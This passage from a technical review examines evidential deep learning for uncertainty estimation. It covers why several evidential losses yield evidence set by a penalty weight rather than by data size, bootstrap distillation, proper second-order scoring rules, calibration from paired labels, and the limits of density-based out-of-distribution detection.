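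The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues fits the same scheme if a Gaussian around p replaces the class probabilities as the model of the label. The target density is then proportional to exp(−‖p − η(x)‖²/λ), which is centred on the true class probabilities η(x) and has a width that again depends only on λ. This covers a version of the loss that penalizes the divergence of the whole output from the flat Dirichlet. Sensoy and colleagues reset the labelled class's parameter to 1 before computing the penalty, so the theorem does not cover their original loss. The minimizer of that loss does not depend on N either, because the average loss at an input depends only on η(x) and the penalty weight. For an input whose label is certain, the original loss has no finite minimizer, since more evidence for the right class always lowers it.

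### Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ

Aleatoric uncertainty should depend only on the data, but under the minimizer it varies with a training setting. The table gives the values for an image in a ten-class problem. The image's label is certain, so its true aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

| λ | Total evidence | Mean probability of the correct class | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
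|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.18 | 1.93 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,010 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,010 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

Shen and colleagues confirmed this dependence on λ in trained networks. They also trained networks on samples of different sizes and measured the average mutual information on held-out test data. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant. They found the same on image data and on three clusters of points in the plane.

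They describe the defect as uncertainty that never vanishes, but at their default λ of 10⁻⁴ the minimizer's mutual information is already close to zero. For small λ, the more serious defect is the lack of uncertainty when data is scarce. Under this loss, a network that fits 100 images perfectly should be as certain about them as a network that fits 50,000 images is about those.

### Density models and the certainty budget

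The minimizer applies to a model that can output any Dirichlet for any input, which Posterior Network can't do because its pseudo-counts are N · P(z) and the density P(z) integrates to one. If the encoder and the flows stayed fixed, the pseudo-counts at every point would grow in proportion to the number of training examples, as evidence should.

But training changes both. The loss is lowest when every training input has 1/λ pseudo-counts, and the model can reach this by spreading a class evenly over a latent region of volume λ · N_c. With λ = 10⁻⁵ and 5,000 examples, the region has a volume of 0.05, the same as a six-dimensional cube with edges of length 0.61. With 500 examples, the volume is 0.005 and the edges have length 0.41. So with a tenth of the data, the encoder only has to shrink the region's edges by a third to give each input the same evidence. The certainty budget does not prevent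 this, because it does not fix the scale of the latent space.

The loss changes little as the evidence approaches the target, though. In the earlier ten-class example, 1,290 pseudo-counts for the correct class already reduced uncertain cross-entropy to 0.007, so raising them to 100,000 barely lowers it further. A trained model can therefore stop far short of the minimizer, with an amount of evidence that depends on its architecture and the length of training. Shen and colleagues included Posterior Network and Natural Posterior Network in this part of their study, and report the same near-constant uncertainty for evidential methods in general.

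Some researchers deliberately rely on incomplete training to estimate uncertainty. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates distributions over relevance and bias from user interactions, reports that its optimization does not converge to an appropriate epistemic distribution. It uses entropy regularization and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, and treats the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty.

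The theorem applies only to inputs like the training data, because the loss averages over those. On other inputs, the certainty budget still gives density models an advantage over direct evidential networks.

On images, this advantage depends on the encoder. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional latent space and plotted its uncertainty. The density model assigned high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended, but the encoder had mapped the out-of-distribution images to the same region as the in-distribution images, a clear case of feature collapse.

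### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

If these networks do not measure knowledge, their success at OOD detection needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues compare them with a method that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020. That method trains an ordinary classifier to have low energy (the quantity from which GEBM builds its score) on ID inputs and high energy on OOD inputs. In a direct evidential network with exponential outputs, the energy is −ln α₀, so low energy is the same as high total evidence.

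The energy method penalizes ID inputs whose energy is above one threshold and OOD inputs whose energy is below another. Evidential training with an OOD sample has nearly the same effect, with thresholds of −ln(1/λ) and −ln K. For ten classes and λ = 10⁻⁴, these are −9.2 and −2.3. On this reading, the Dirichlet distribution is a computational convenience, and α₀ is a detection score with no statistical meaning. Methods that train without OOD data are less similar to the energy method because they have no term that raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs.

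Under the energy interpretation, a wide gap between the two thresholds should help detection. Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.1 and 10⁻⁴ and tested on SVHN, FashionMNIST, Tiny-ImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ gave better detection on average, whereas Charpentier and colleagues had reported that λ made little difference.

The reading also suggests that the precise loss should matter little. To test this, Shen and colleagues replaced the divergence with a plain squared error between logarithms,

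‖ln α(x) − ln(1 + 1_y/λ)‖²,

which has no Bayesian justification. Detection of OOD images and of ambiguous images was about as good as before. The two losses are close only when labels are nearly certain. For an image that carries each of two labels half the time, with ten classes and λ = 10⁻⁴, the original minimizer has a total evidence of 10,010 and the substitute's has about 208. Most CIFAR-10 images have a clear label, so this difference had little opportunity to affect the results.

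On the two-dimensional data, using a density model or out-of-distribution (OOD) data mattered more than the choice of loss. Belief matching, which uses neither, could not separate the clusters from the empty space around them, and methods that used either technique did better. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, neither technique gave a clear advantage.

For Prior Networks, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, because removing the batch normalization layers improved detection. That may also explain why other groups could not reproduce the strong results of Malinin and Gales.

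### Distilling a bootstrap ensemble

Shen and colleagues argue that the learned evidence does not depend on the amount of data because evidential training leaves out model uncertainty. A larger dataset leaves fewer plausible sets of weights, but evidential training keeps only one set however much data there is, so the network has to fit an artificial target.

Their remedy is to build a better target first. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary classifier on each. For every training image, this gives 100 probability vectors. They then train one Dirichlet network to assign high density to these vectors, by minimizing

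−Σ_i Σ_j ln Dir(p_j(x_i); α(x_i)),

where p_j(x_i) is the prediction of classifier j for image i. The spread of the Dirichlet now imitates the disagreement between classifiers, and prediction takes one pass.

The coin example shows why the spread across random subsets responds to the amount of data. If we draw many random subsets of 8 tosses from the 10, the share of heads in each subset has a standard deviation of 0.076. For subsets of 800 from the 1,000 tosses, it is 0.007. The spread falls about tenfold, as it should, but it is only about half the standard deviation of the Bayesian posterior, because the subsets overlap heavily and, unlike classical bootstrap samples, never contain the same toss twice. A network's random initialization can add to the disagreement, so this calculation does not carry over directly to image classifiers.

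In the experiments, the epistemic uncertainty of the distilled network fell steadily as the training set grew, unlike that of the other methods. Shen and colleagues do not prove that it vanishes as the amount of data goes to infinity, and they leave that analysis to future work.

The table compares OOD detection and classification. The second column gives the AUC-ROC of mutual information, averaged over the four OOD datasets for CIFAR-10. The next two columns give the AUC-ROC for detecting the network's errors from the entropy of its mean prediction. Fisher-EDL is a variant of the squared-error method that weights the error by Fisher information.

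| Method | OOD detection, CIFAR-10 | Error detection, CIFAR-10 | Error detection, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 76.0 | 86.0 | 80.8 | 57.9 |
| Belief matching | 94.3 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 54.3 |
| Squared error (Sensoy and colleagues) | 92.9 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 62.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 89.9 | 90.4 | 85.8 | 55.9 |
| Posterior Network | 91.8 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 58.0 |
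| Natural Posterior Network | 20.0 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 56.0 |
| Ensemble distillation | 93.3 | 89.8 | 83.0 | 65.0 |
| Dropout distillation | 87.8 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 61.0 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 94.9 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 65.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap version of distillation leads belief matching by only half a point, although Shen and colleagues claim a clear advantage for distillation. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distillation averaged 75.7 on the OOD tests, belief matching 70.6 and Posterior Network 67.3. Shen and colleagues report that the bootstrap version did especially well on CIFAR-100. Dropout distillation averaged only 58.8 on the same OOD tests, so the method used to create disagreement matters. Fisher-EDL beat all the distilled networks at error detection on CIFAR-100, although it was less accurate and so had more errors to detect.

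Natural Posterior Network's mutual information ranked out-of-distribution images as more familiar than in-distribution images on all four CIFAR-10 tests. With differential entropy, its average was 63. This reproduction reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 87.9% that Charpentier and colleagues reported, so the training setup may explain part of the failure.

Bootstrap distillation requires training 100 classifiers before the final one, which removes much of the computational saving that motivated evidential networks. Detection improved as the number of classifiers rose from 5 to 100, mainly on CIFAR-100. The comparison omits the ensembles themselves, so it does not measure how much quality is lost by distilling them to make prediction fast.

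### A variational derivation with the same minimizer

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, propose a more principled loss instead. They object that the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues leaves the labelled class unconstrained, so a network can lower its loss by inflating its features and weights. Their method, VI-EDL, treats the class probabilities as a hidden variable with a flat Dirichlet prior and the label as a Gaussian observation around them. The resulting evidence lower bound gives the loss

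E‖y − p‖² + λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1,…,1)],

where λ is the weight that they call β. The penalty now covers all classes.

Shen and colleagues analysed this version of the squared-error loss, so their theorem applies to it directly, though Tang and colleagues do not cite it. The derivation makes λ interpretable, since the loss is an exact lower bound when λ is twice the assumed variance of the Gaussian label noise. But that variance is a modelling choice and does not depend on the number of training examples.

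Tang and colleagues report λ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For an image whose label is certain, minimizing the loss over all Dirichlet distributions gives the correct class only about 0.35 units of evidence and a mean probability of 0.13. The vacuity is 0.97, so a network that reached this minimum would be almost maximally uncertain about its own training images. With λ = 0.1, the correct class gets between five and six units of evidence and a mean probability of 0.41. Tang and colleagues elsewhere describe choosing λ from values between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear which optimum their networks were approaching. In either case, the optimum is the same for a hundred training images as for a million.

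The method has a second component that limits evidence by construction. It computes the evidence for class k as

e_k = SoftPlus(γ · (cos(z, r_k) − m)),

where z is the feature vector, r_k is a learned prototype of the class, and γ and m are learned numbers. A cosine never exceeds 1, so no input can receive more than SoftPlus(γ(1 − m)) for any class, however large its features are. This answers the objection that a direct evidential network's evidence can grow without limit away from the data. It does not make the evidence a count, because training determines the cap through γ and m.

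Tang and colleagues prove a generalization bound, which limits the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data. The bound tightens in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A larger training set therefore brings the network's loss on new inputs closer to its training loss, but it does not change the distribution that minimizes the loss.

They use the same bound to justify α = e + 1. The bound grows with the sum of the prior parameters, and they allow only parameters of at least 1, so setting each parameter to 1 minimizes it. This does not show that a value of 1 gives the best predictions or uncertainties.

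VI-EDL detects out-of-distribution data well. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it scored an AUC-ROC of 93.6 on SVHN, 87.9 on flower photographs and 87.6 on CIFAR-100. These scores average 89.7, although the paper reports 91.3. The strongest competitor, a simplified evidential method called Re-EDL, averages 88.3 by the same calculation. With images of blood cells as the ID data, VI-EDL averaged 75.3 against three other kinds of medical image, compared with 64.8 for Natural Posterior Network and 51.7 for an ensemble of five networks.

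However, the baselines were weak. The ordinary network classified only 82.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.0% for the one Malinin and Gales trained, and training lasted at most 30 passes through the data. In an ablation, the full penalty without the cosine layer scored 82.5 on SVHN and the cosine layer without the penalty scored 81.5, so both contribute to the 93.6 scored when they are combined.

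In a test on driving scenes, adding synthetic rain or fog to the images raised average uncertainty from 0.41 to 0.58 for VI-EDL and from 0.25 to 0.31 for the flexible Dirichlet model of Yoon and Kim. Tang and colleagues treat VI-EDL's larger increase as better detection, but λ and the cap on evidence set the scale of each model's uncertainty, and a difference between averages does not show how much the uncertainty values for the two groups of images overlap.

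## Whether labels alone can teach a network its own ignorance

Shen and colleagues showed that several evidential losses produce an amount of evidence that depends on λ, not on the size of the training set. Another loss might do better. An ordinary classifier learns class probabilities from labels because its loss rewards accurate probabilities, and evidential deep learning similarly relies on a loss that rewards accurate uncertainty.

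### What a proper scoring rule rewards

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster announces a probability q of heads and pays −ln q after heads and −ln(1 − q) after tails. The expected cost is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is 0.693 for q = 0.5, 0.611 for q = 0.7 and 0.765 for q = 0.9. The true probability gives the lowest cost. This makes the log-loss a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Both are strictly proper, meaning that no other prediction does as well as the true one. Nobody needs to know the true probability to apply them, because the average loss over many labels approximates the expected cost.

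Labels are random draws from the class distribution, so a network can learn that distribution from them. To learn a Dirichlet distribution in the same way, it would need draws from the Dirichlet, meaning a sample of different probability vectors for the same input. Bengs and colleagues point out that such data cannot exist, because each input has a single true class distribution. A second-order prediction therefore has no such target. It expresses a belief about the class distribution, and the right belief depends on what the learner has seen and assumed.

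They therefore set two minimal requirements, which they state for a coin that the learner observes N times:

1. The expected uncertainty never rises as N grows, and it falls at some point.
2. As N goes to infinity, the prediction converges to a spike at the true probability.

### Averaged losses and the entropy penalty

Their first theorem covers losses that average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution, such as uncertain cross-entropy without an entropy term. If the ordinary loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss of the mean prediction is never larger than the average loss. Concentrating any second-order distribution entirely at its mean therefore never increases the loss, regardless of what the labels are or how few there are.

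With seven heads in ten tosses, the Bayesian posterior Beta(8,4) has an average uncertain cross-entropy of 0.655, while a spike at 0.7 has a lower one, 0.611. After a single toss that lands heads, the prediction that minimizes this loss is a spike at 1, which expresses complete certainty that the coin never lands tails. The first requirement fails because the uncertainty is zero from the start and cannot fall.

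The other two theorems add a penalty, weighted by λ, for distance from the flat distribution. When λ is large, spreading the spike out slightly lowers the weighted penalty by more than enough to offset the small loss of accuracy, so the prediction stays spread out even after infinitely many tosses, which violates the second requirement. According to the third theorem, when λ is small enough, the reduction in the penalty never offsets the loss of accuracy, and the prediction is again a spike at every N.

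Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that some values of λ may lie between the two ranges, where neither theorem applies, and they expect tighter bounds to narrow this gap. The correction by Shen and colleagues closes it, because under any fixed positive λ the prediction stays spread out and the second requirement fails. The third theorem still fails if entropy is read as discrete, so that a spike has an entropy of zero. Moving a small share t of the probability from the spike to a neighbouring value reduces accuracy in proportion to t but adds entropy of roughly t · ln(1/t), so for any positive λ a slightly spread prediction scores better than a spike.

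The first requirement can fail too. For a fair coin with log-loss and λ = 1, the minimizer after one toss is Beta(2,1) or Beta(1,2), with a differential entropy of −0.19. After very many tosses it is Beta(1.5,1.5), with an entropy of −0.05. The total evidence is 3 in both cases, and by the entropy measure the learner has become less certain with more data.

### A simulation with a different penalty

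Bengs and colleagues also numerically computed minimizers for a fair coin and for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. They used the squared-error loss, searched over mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions and repeated each setting ten times. To measure uncertainty, they divided the range of possible biases into 1,000 bins and computed the discrete entropy in bits. This entropy is 0 when one bin holds all the probability and 9.97 when the distribution is flat. The table shows the averages for the fair coin.

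| λ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 7.69 | 5.98 | 4.37 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

Bengs and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theorems, since a tiny λ gives a spike and a large λ keeps the prediction far from a spike even at large N. But in every row with λ of at least 0.1, the entropy falls as N grows, eventually by about 1.7 bits for every tenfold increase in N. The theorems don't predict this decline, because they concern a loss whose penalty applies to every example.

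The numbers fit a penalty that counts only once for the whole dataset. In that case the objective is Σ E(p − y_n)² − λH, where y_n is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its minimizer is approximately a normal distribution around the observed share of heads, with variance λ/(2N), and its entropy is

log₂(1000 · √(πeλ/N)) bits.

For λ = 0.1 and N = 100, the formula gives 6.530, which matches the published value to three decimals. The published value is the same for λ = 10 and N = 10,000, which have the same ratio λ/N. With a penalty on every example, the entropy for λ = 0.1 would be about 9.7 bits at any large N. Only the row for λ = 10⁻⁵ does not fit. At N = 10, the formula gives an entropy of about 1.5 bits, but the table has 0, so the numerical search may have settled on a spike.

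The simulation therefore illustrates a remedy that Bengs and colleagues mention themselves, letting λ decrease as N grows, and does not test the theorems. They object to this remedy because someone outside the learner then controls its uncertainty.

The simulation does support another of their criticisms, that the uncertainty was practically the same for the two coins. After 1,000 tosses, the Bayesian posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.016 for the fair coin and 0.007 for the biased one, but the squared-error loss gives the same standard deviation for both. Matching the posterior would require λ = 0.5 for the fair coin and about 0.1 for the biased one, so no single weight matches both.

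### Why no loss can reward an honest spread

These results concern particular losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could work. Since there is no true second-order distribution, they compare the announced distribution Q̂ with the learner's own belief Q. A learner who believes Q expects the loss

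S(Q̂, Q) = E_{p∼Q} E_{y∼p} [L(Q̂, y)].

The loss L is proper in this second-order sense if announcing Q is never worse than announcing anything else.

The formula draws a probability vector from Q and then a label from that vector. The overall chance of class k is therefore the mean probability m_k under Q, and

S(Q̂, Q) = Σ_k m_k · L(Q̂, k).

A learner's expected loss depends on its belief Q only through the mean of Q. Consider one learner who believes Dir(1,1,1) and another who believes Dir(30,30,30). Both beliefs have mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the two learners expect the same loss from any given announcement. A loss is proper if announcing one's true belief is never worse than announcing another. Under a proper loss, Dir(1,1,1) must therefore be at least as good an announcement as Dir(30,30,30) for the first learner and at most as good for the second, so the two announcements tie. The same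 argument applies to any two beliefs with the same mean, so no second-order loss is strictly proper. Cross-entropy of the mean is an example of a loss that is proper but not strictly proper.

Bengs and colleagues try to prove a stronger result, that no loss in either of two groups can be proper. Losses in the first group always favour the prediction with the higher mean probability for the observed class, which the paper associates with overly sharp predictions. Losses in the second sometimes favour a lower mean probability and also satisfy an inequality involving the remaining classes. Bengs and colleagues associate these losses with strong entropy penalties and overly flat predictions. They show that the loss of evidential regression meets the analogous condition for real-valued targets, but admit that the two groups do not cover every possible loss.

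The claim about the first group, as worded in the January 2023 preprint, is too strong. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction is 2(1 − m_y)², where m_y is the mean probability of the observed class. This loss always falls when m_y rises, so it belongs to the group, but it is proper because it is the Brier score of the mean. The counterexample does not help evidential learning, because the loss does not depend on the spread.

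Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences the learner's uncertainty estimates. Their argument concerns data with isolated labels, where a loss compares a distribution over probabilities with a single outcome.

### Comparing learned distributions with resampled training sets

Even if no loss rewards the right spread, a trained network might come close to it for other reasons. Checking this requires a reference distribution. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose one based on how predictions vary with the choice of training data. They imagine drawing many training sets of size N and training an ordinary network on each. The distribution of these networks' predictions at an input x is the reference for x.

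For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the reference is the distribution of the observed share of heads, which has a standard deviation of 0.145 for 10 tosses, 0.046 for 100 and 0.014 for 1,000. With λ = 0.01, minimising uncertain cross-entropy with an entropy penalty on every toss gives a standard deviation of about 0.045 at all three sizes, so the learned spread is about right for 100 tosses, too narrow for 10 and too wide for 1,000.

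Jürgens and colleagues do not treat the reference as a true value, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimizer. It also measures only the variation between networks, so if all the resampled networks make the same error, the reference is narrow around the wrong value.

In their classification experiment, inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). They trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 points and resampled the data 100 times for the reference. They evaluated the networks on inputs between 0 and 1, so half of that range had no training data. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the evidential versions output the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

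Evidential losses combine the second-order distribution with an ordinary loss in one of two ways, which fail differently. Posterior Network averages the loss over the distribution. Without an entropy term, this produced distributions concentrated almost at a single point, as the Jensen argument predicts. In a second experiment with 40 random initializations on the same 1,000 points, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. An entropy term with λ = 0.01 slowed this growth and widened the predicted distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data.

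Evidential regression instead averages the predictions first and then computes the loss. This leaves the second-order parameters undetermined. Meinert and Lavin had shown this for regression, and Jürgens and colleagues prove it for Dirichlet distributions. In the experiment, networks trained on the same data learned widely different Beta parameters, depending on their initialization. The entropy term reduced this variation.

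Counts are an exception, since the parameters of a Gamma distribution over Poisson rates are identifiable. Averaging Poisson distributions over a Gamma(α, β) gives a negative binomial distribution with mean α/β and variance (α/β)(1 + 1/β), so the data determine β through how much the variance of the counts exceeds their mean. But this excess is a property of the counts and does not vanish as the dataset grows. Jürgens and colleagues therefore consider the resulting epistemic uncertainty arbitrary here too.

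They also measured the distance between the learned distributions and the reference for values of λ from 0 to 0.5. It was fairly large at inputs with and without training data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude did not seem to alter the pattern much. This finding is more informative than their theorem about the entropy term. They proved only that, for every data source, the learned distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input, so another λ could still work for a given problem.

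The proof shows that minimizing a loss with a penalty is equivalent to minimizing the loss under a limit on the penalty summed over the training points. Jürgens and colleagues call this limit an "uncertainty budget". The weight λ sets this budget, whereas Posterior Network's certainty budget is the number of training examples.

Both simulations, one for classification and one for regression, use small networks and generated data, because computing a reference requires repeated draws from the true data source. The simulations show that the failure occurs in simple problems but do not measure how large it is in image classifiers.

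### Rankings, priors and densities

Jürgens and colleagues conclude, as Meinert and colleagues had for evidential regression, that the uncertainty values are meaningful only relative to one another. They think evidential methods probably perform well at OOD detection because it needs only a ranking. They suggest that the scores could work as estimates of how densely the training data fill the feature space, and call for more research on this. Shen and colleagues' comparison with energy-based detectors suggests something similar.

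A density model like Posterior Network's adds information about where the inputs lie, which the labels do not contain. The theorems about coins do not contradict this, since a coin has no inputs. However, the density is a better basis for ordering inputs than for counting observations.

A prior can also supply what the labels lack, but in a classifier it needs an assumption about how much we can infer about an image from the label of a similar one.

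Later, Tang and colleagues proposed a variational loss whose minimizer is still the same for any amount of data, and Meneghini and colleagues used resampled ensembles instead of a new evidential loss.

### Two labels for the same input

Suppose someone tosses 1,000 different coins once each and gets about 500 heads. All the coins may be fair, or half may always land heads and the rest always tails. A model that cannot tell the coins apart should predict 50% in both cases, and the data cannot show which case is true. Tossing every coin a second time would show which, because fair coins repeat their first result only about half the time and fixed coins always repeat it.

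Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this idea. They measure how much the true probabilities vary among the inputs that a model treats alike. This variation has a correct value, unlike a belief about a single input, so it can serve as the missing training target. They call a model second-order calibrated if its predictions match the average true probabilities within each such group and its variance estimates match the variation around that average.

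The network predicts the joint distribution of two independent labels for the same input. With ten classes, its output is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities, and it trains with ordinary cross-entropy. A network that already knows the true class distribution gains nothing from seeing the first label before it predicts the second. Any gain reveals a gap in its knowledge. For a class y, the estimated variance is

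V(y) = p(y) · (p(y|y) − p(y)),

where p(y|y) is the predicted probability that the second label is y if the first one was.

In a group of coins that look the same, half have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. The best single prediction for the chance of heads is 0.5. If a coin's first toss lands heads, the probability that its next toss does too is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The formula gives 0.5 · (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, the variance of a quantity that is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. If all the coins were fair, the first toss would not change the prediction and the variance would be zero.

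Johnson and colleagues prove that calibrated predictions of pairs are equivalent to second-order calibration. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the true class distribution, and it leads to a confidence interval. For example, if the variance is 0.0005, at least 95% of the inputs with that prediction have a true probability within 0.1 of the predicted one. The bound is loose, and for the coins with a variance of 0.16 the interval is wider than the range from 0 to 1.

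Pairs can also correct a model that is not calibrated. If p̂ is a model's predicted probability of heads and y₁ and y₂ are two independent tosses, recorded as 1 or 0, then

E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)².

The average of this product over held-out pairs therefore estimates the model's squared error without requiring the true probability p. With one label, the expected value of (y − p̂)² also includes the variance of the coin flip, p(1 − p), and the data cannot separate the two terms. Johnson and colleagues use the paired estimate to construct confidence intervals that hold for any binary classifier, although their example used a million held-out pairs.

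They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The models had to predict the share of annotators who chose each class. All models trained first on another set with three labels per image, then on half of the CIFAR-10H images. The other half served as the test set. The baselines received the same pairs of labels as separate examples. SNGP is a network that limits how much its layers distort distances and has an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. The table gives averages over eight runs. The errors are sums over the classes, and the calibration error measures the mismatch between the predicted and the actual squared error.

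| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Second-order calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 | 88.5 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 94.9 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 93.6 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 94.9 |

Evidential deep learning did worst by far, mostly because its class probabilities were poor. Its ordinary calibration error was 1.04, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the other methods in the table. It predicted about as much uncertainty as the pair models did, but its actual error was six to eight times as large. A better-trained evidential network might have scored closer to the other methods.

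The ensemble's results are a stronger argument for using pairs. It tied with the SNGP version for the highest accuracy but underestimated its squared error almost fourfold. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels. The ensemble's actual error rose to 0.148 while its predicted error stayed at 0.014, whereas the SNGP pair model predicted an error of 0.153 and had an actual error of 0.150. All eight ensemble members can miss the same pattern, and their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge. A reference distribution from resampled training sets would miss such shared errors too.

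Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of sample answers to make true statements about the digits of π, and used the ratio p(y)/p(y|y) as a confidence score. For a calibrated model, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on the share of statements that could never occur in the training answers, which here means false ones. The actual rates were usually slightly below the limit. But a few samples had ratios of 10,000 or more, although a calibrated model's ratio can never exceed 1. These samples tended to be malformed texts unlike the training data. Calibration on pairs applies to typical inputs and gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution ones.

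### More than two labels

Two labels per input determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not the average entropy, which is a common measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose again that half of the coins in a group have a 90% chance of heads and half have 10%. Their average entropy is 0.325 nats. In another group, 32% of the coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair. This group has the same mean (0.5) and variance (0.16), but its average entropy is 0.250 nats. Pairs of tosses have the same probabilities in both groups, but four tosses per coin can distinguish them, because all four agree with probability 0.656 in the first group and 0.685 in the second.

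*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach to k labels per input. The method guarantees that the predicted aleatoric uncertainty matches the true average aleatoric uncertainty over the inputs that receive the same prediction, again without assumptions about the data. It can be applied during training or to an existing model, and small values of k give useful results.

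Most datasets have only one label per input. Several independent labels are available when many people annotate the same image, or when a model learns from another model that can answer repeatedly. The amount of data required grows with the number of classes raised to the power k, where k is the number of labels per input. Ten classes give 100 pairs of labels and 10,000 ordered sets of four, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet give a million pairs. The paper leaves open how to reduce the amount of data needed, whether to use a fixed labelling budget for more labels per input or for more inputs, and how to use higher-order calibration for OOD detection.

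## What these methods detect as out of distribution

OOD detection needs only a ranking of inputs, so an evidence value can be useful for it without measuring knowledge. The detector classifies an input as OOD if its total evidence α₀ is below a threshold. Developers rarely have samples of the OOD data their model will receive, but they can set the threshold on held-out ID data, for example at the value that 5% of ID inputs fall below.

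The share of OOD inputs that such a threshold catches depends on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs catches 57% of OOD inputs at an AUC-ROC of 90, 32% at 80 and 7% at 55. When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms are false even with a good detector. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the AUC-ROC is 90, this threshold flags 57 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs.

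### Invalid inputs, unrelated datasets and new classes

The OOD inputs that are easiest to detect lie outside the valid range, such as the unscaled images in the Posterior Network tests. Far-OOD inputs are valid but come from an unrelated source, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Near-OOD inputs are of the same kind as the training data but do not belong to any training class, such as a fox given to a classifier trained on cats and dogs.

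Researchers define near and far out-of-distribution (OOD) data differently. Charpentier and colleagues left CIFAR-100 out of their CIFAR-10 tests. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) used only the 50 CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers and household items. Hofman and colleagues used all of CIFAR-100 as their near-OOD test.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD data were SSB-hard, which contains 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with the 1,000 training classes, and NINCO, which contains 5,879 images, each checked individually to make sure that it shows no ImageNet class. The far-OOD data were photographs of textures and wildlife. The near-OOD sets were not always harder to detect than the far-OOD sets. An ensemble of ten networks had an AUC-ROC of 71.7 on SSB-hard and 84.9 on NINCO, compared with 82.5 on textures and 81.5 on wildlife.

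### Why densities over pixels fail

Flagging images that have low density under a generative model can miss unfamiliar ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assign higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images.

The number of dimensions is part of the reason. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the standardized training images followed a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, their squared distance from the centre would almost always be close to 3,072, and the log-density would fall by half the squared distance. A plain grey image would sit at the centre, so its log-density would be 1,536 higher than that of a typical training image, although no training image looks like it. Halving the contrast of a typical image would raise its log-density by 1,152. Images of house numbers have smoother and less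 varied pixels than photographs of objects, so they get higher densities.

Real images are not Gaussian, but normalizing flows trained on them have a related problem. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2020 that flows mainly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in most natural images, and learn little about what the images show. At three bits per colour value, roughly what good models need, a 32×32 image takes more than 9,000 bits to encode, of which its class, one of ten, accounts for at most 3.3. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that density estimation and generative models have fundamental limitations as OOD detectors.

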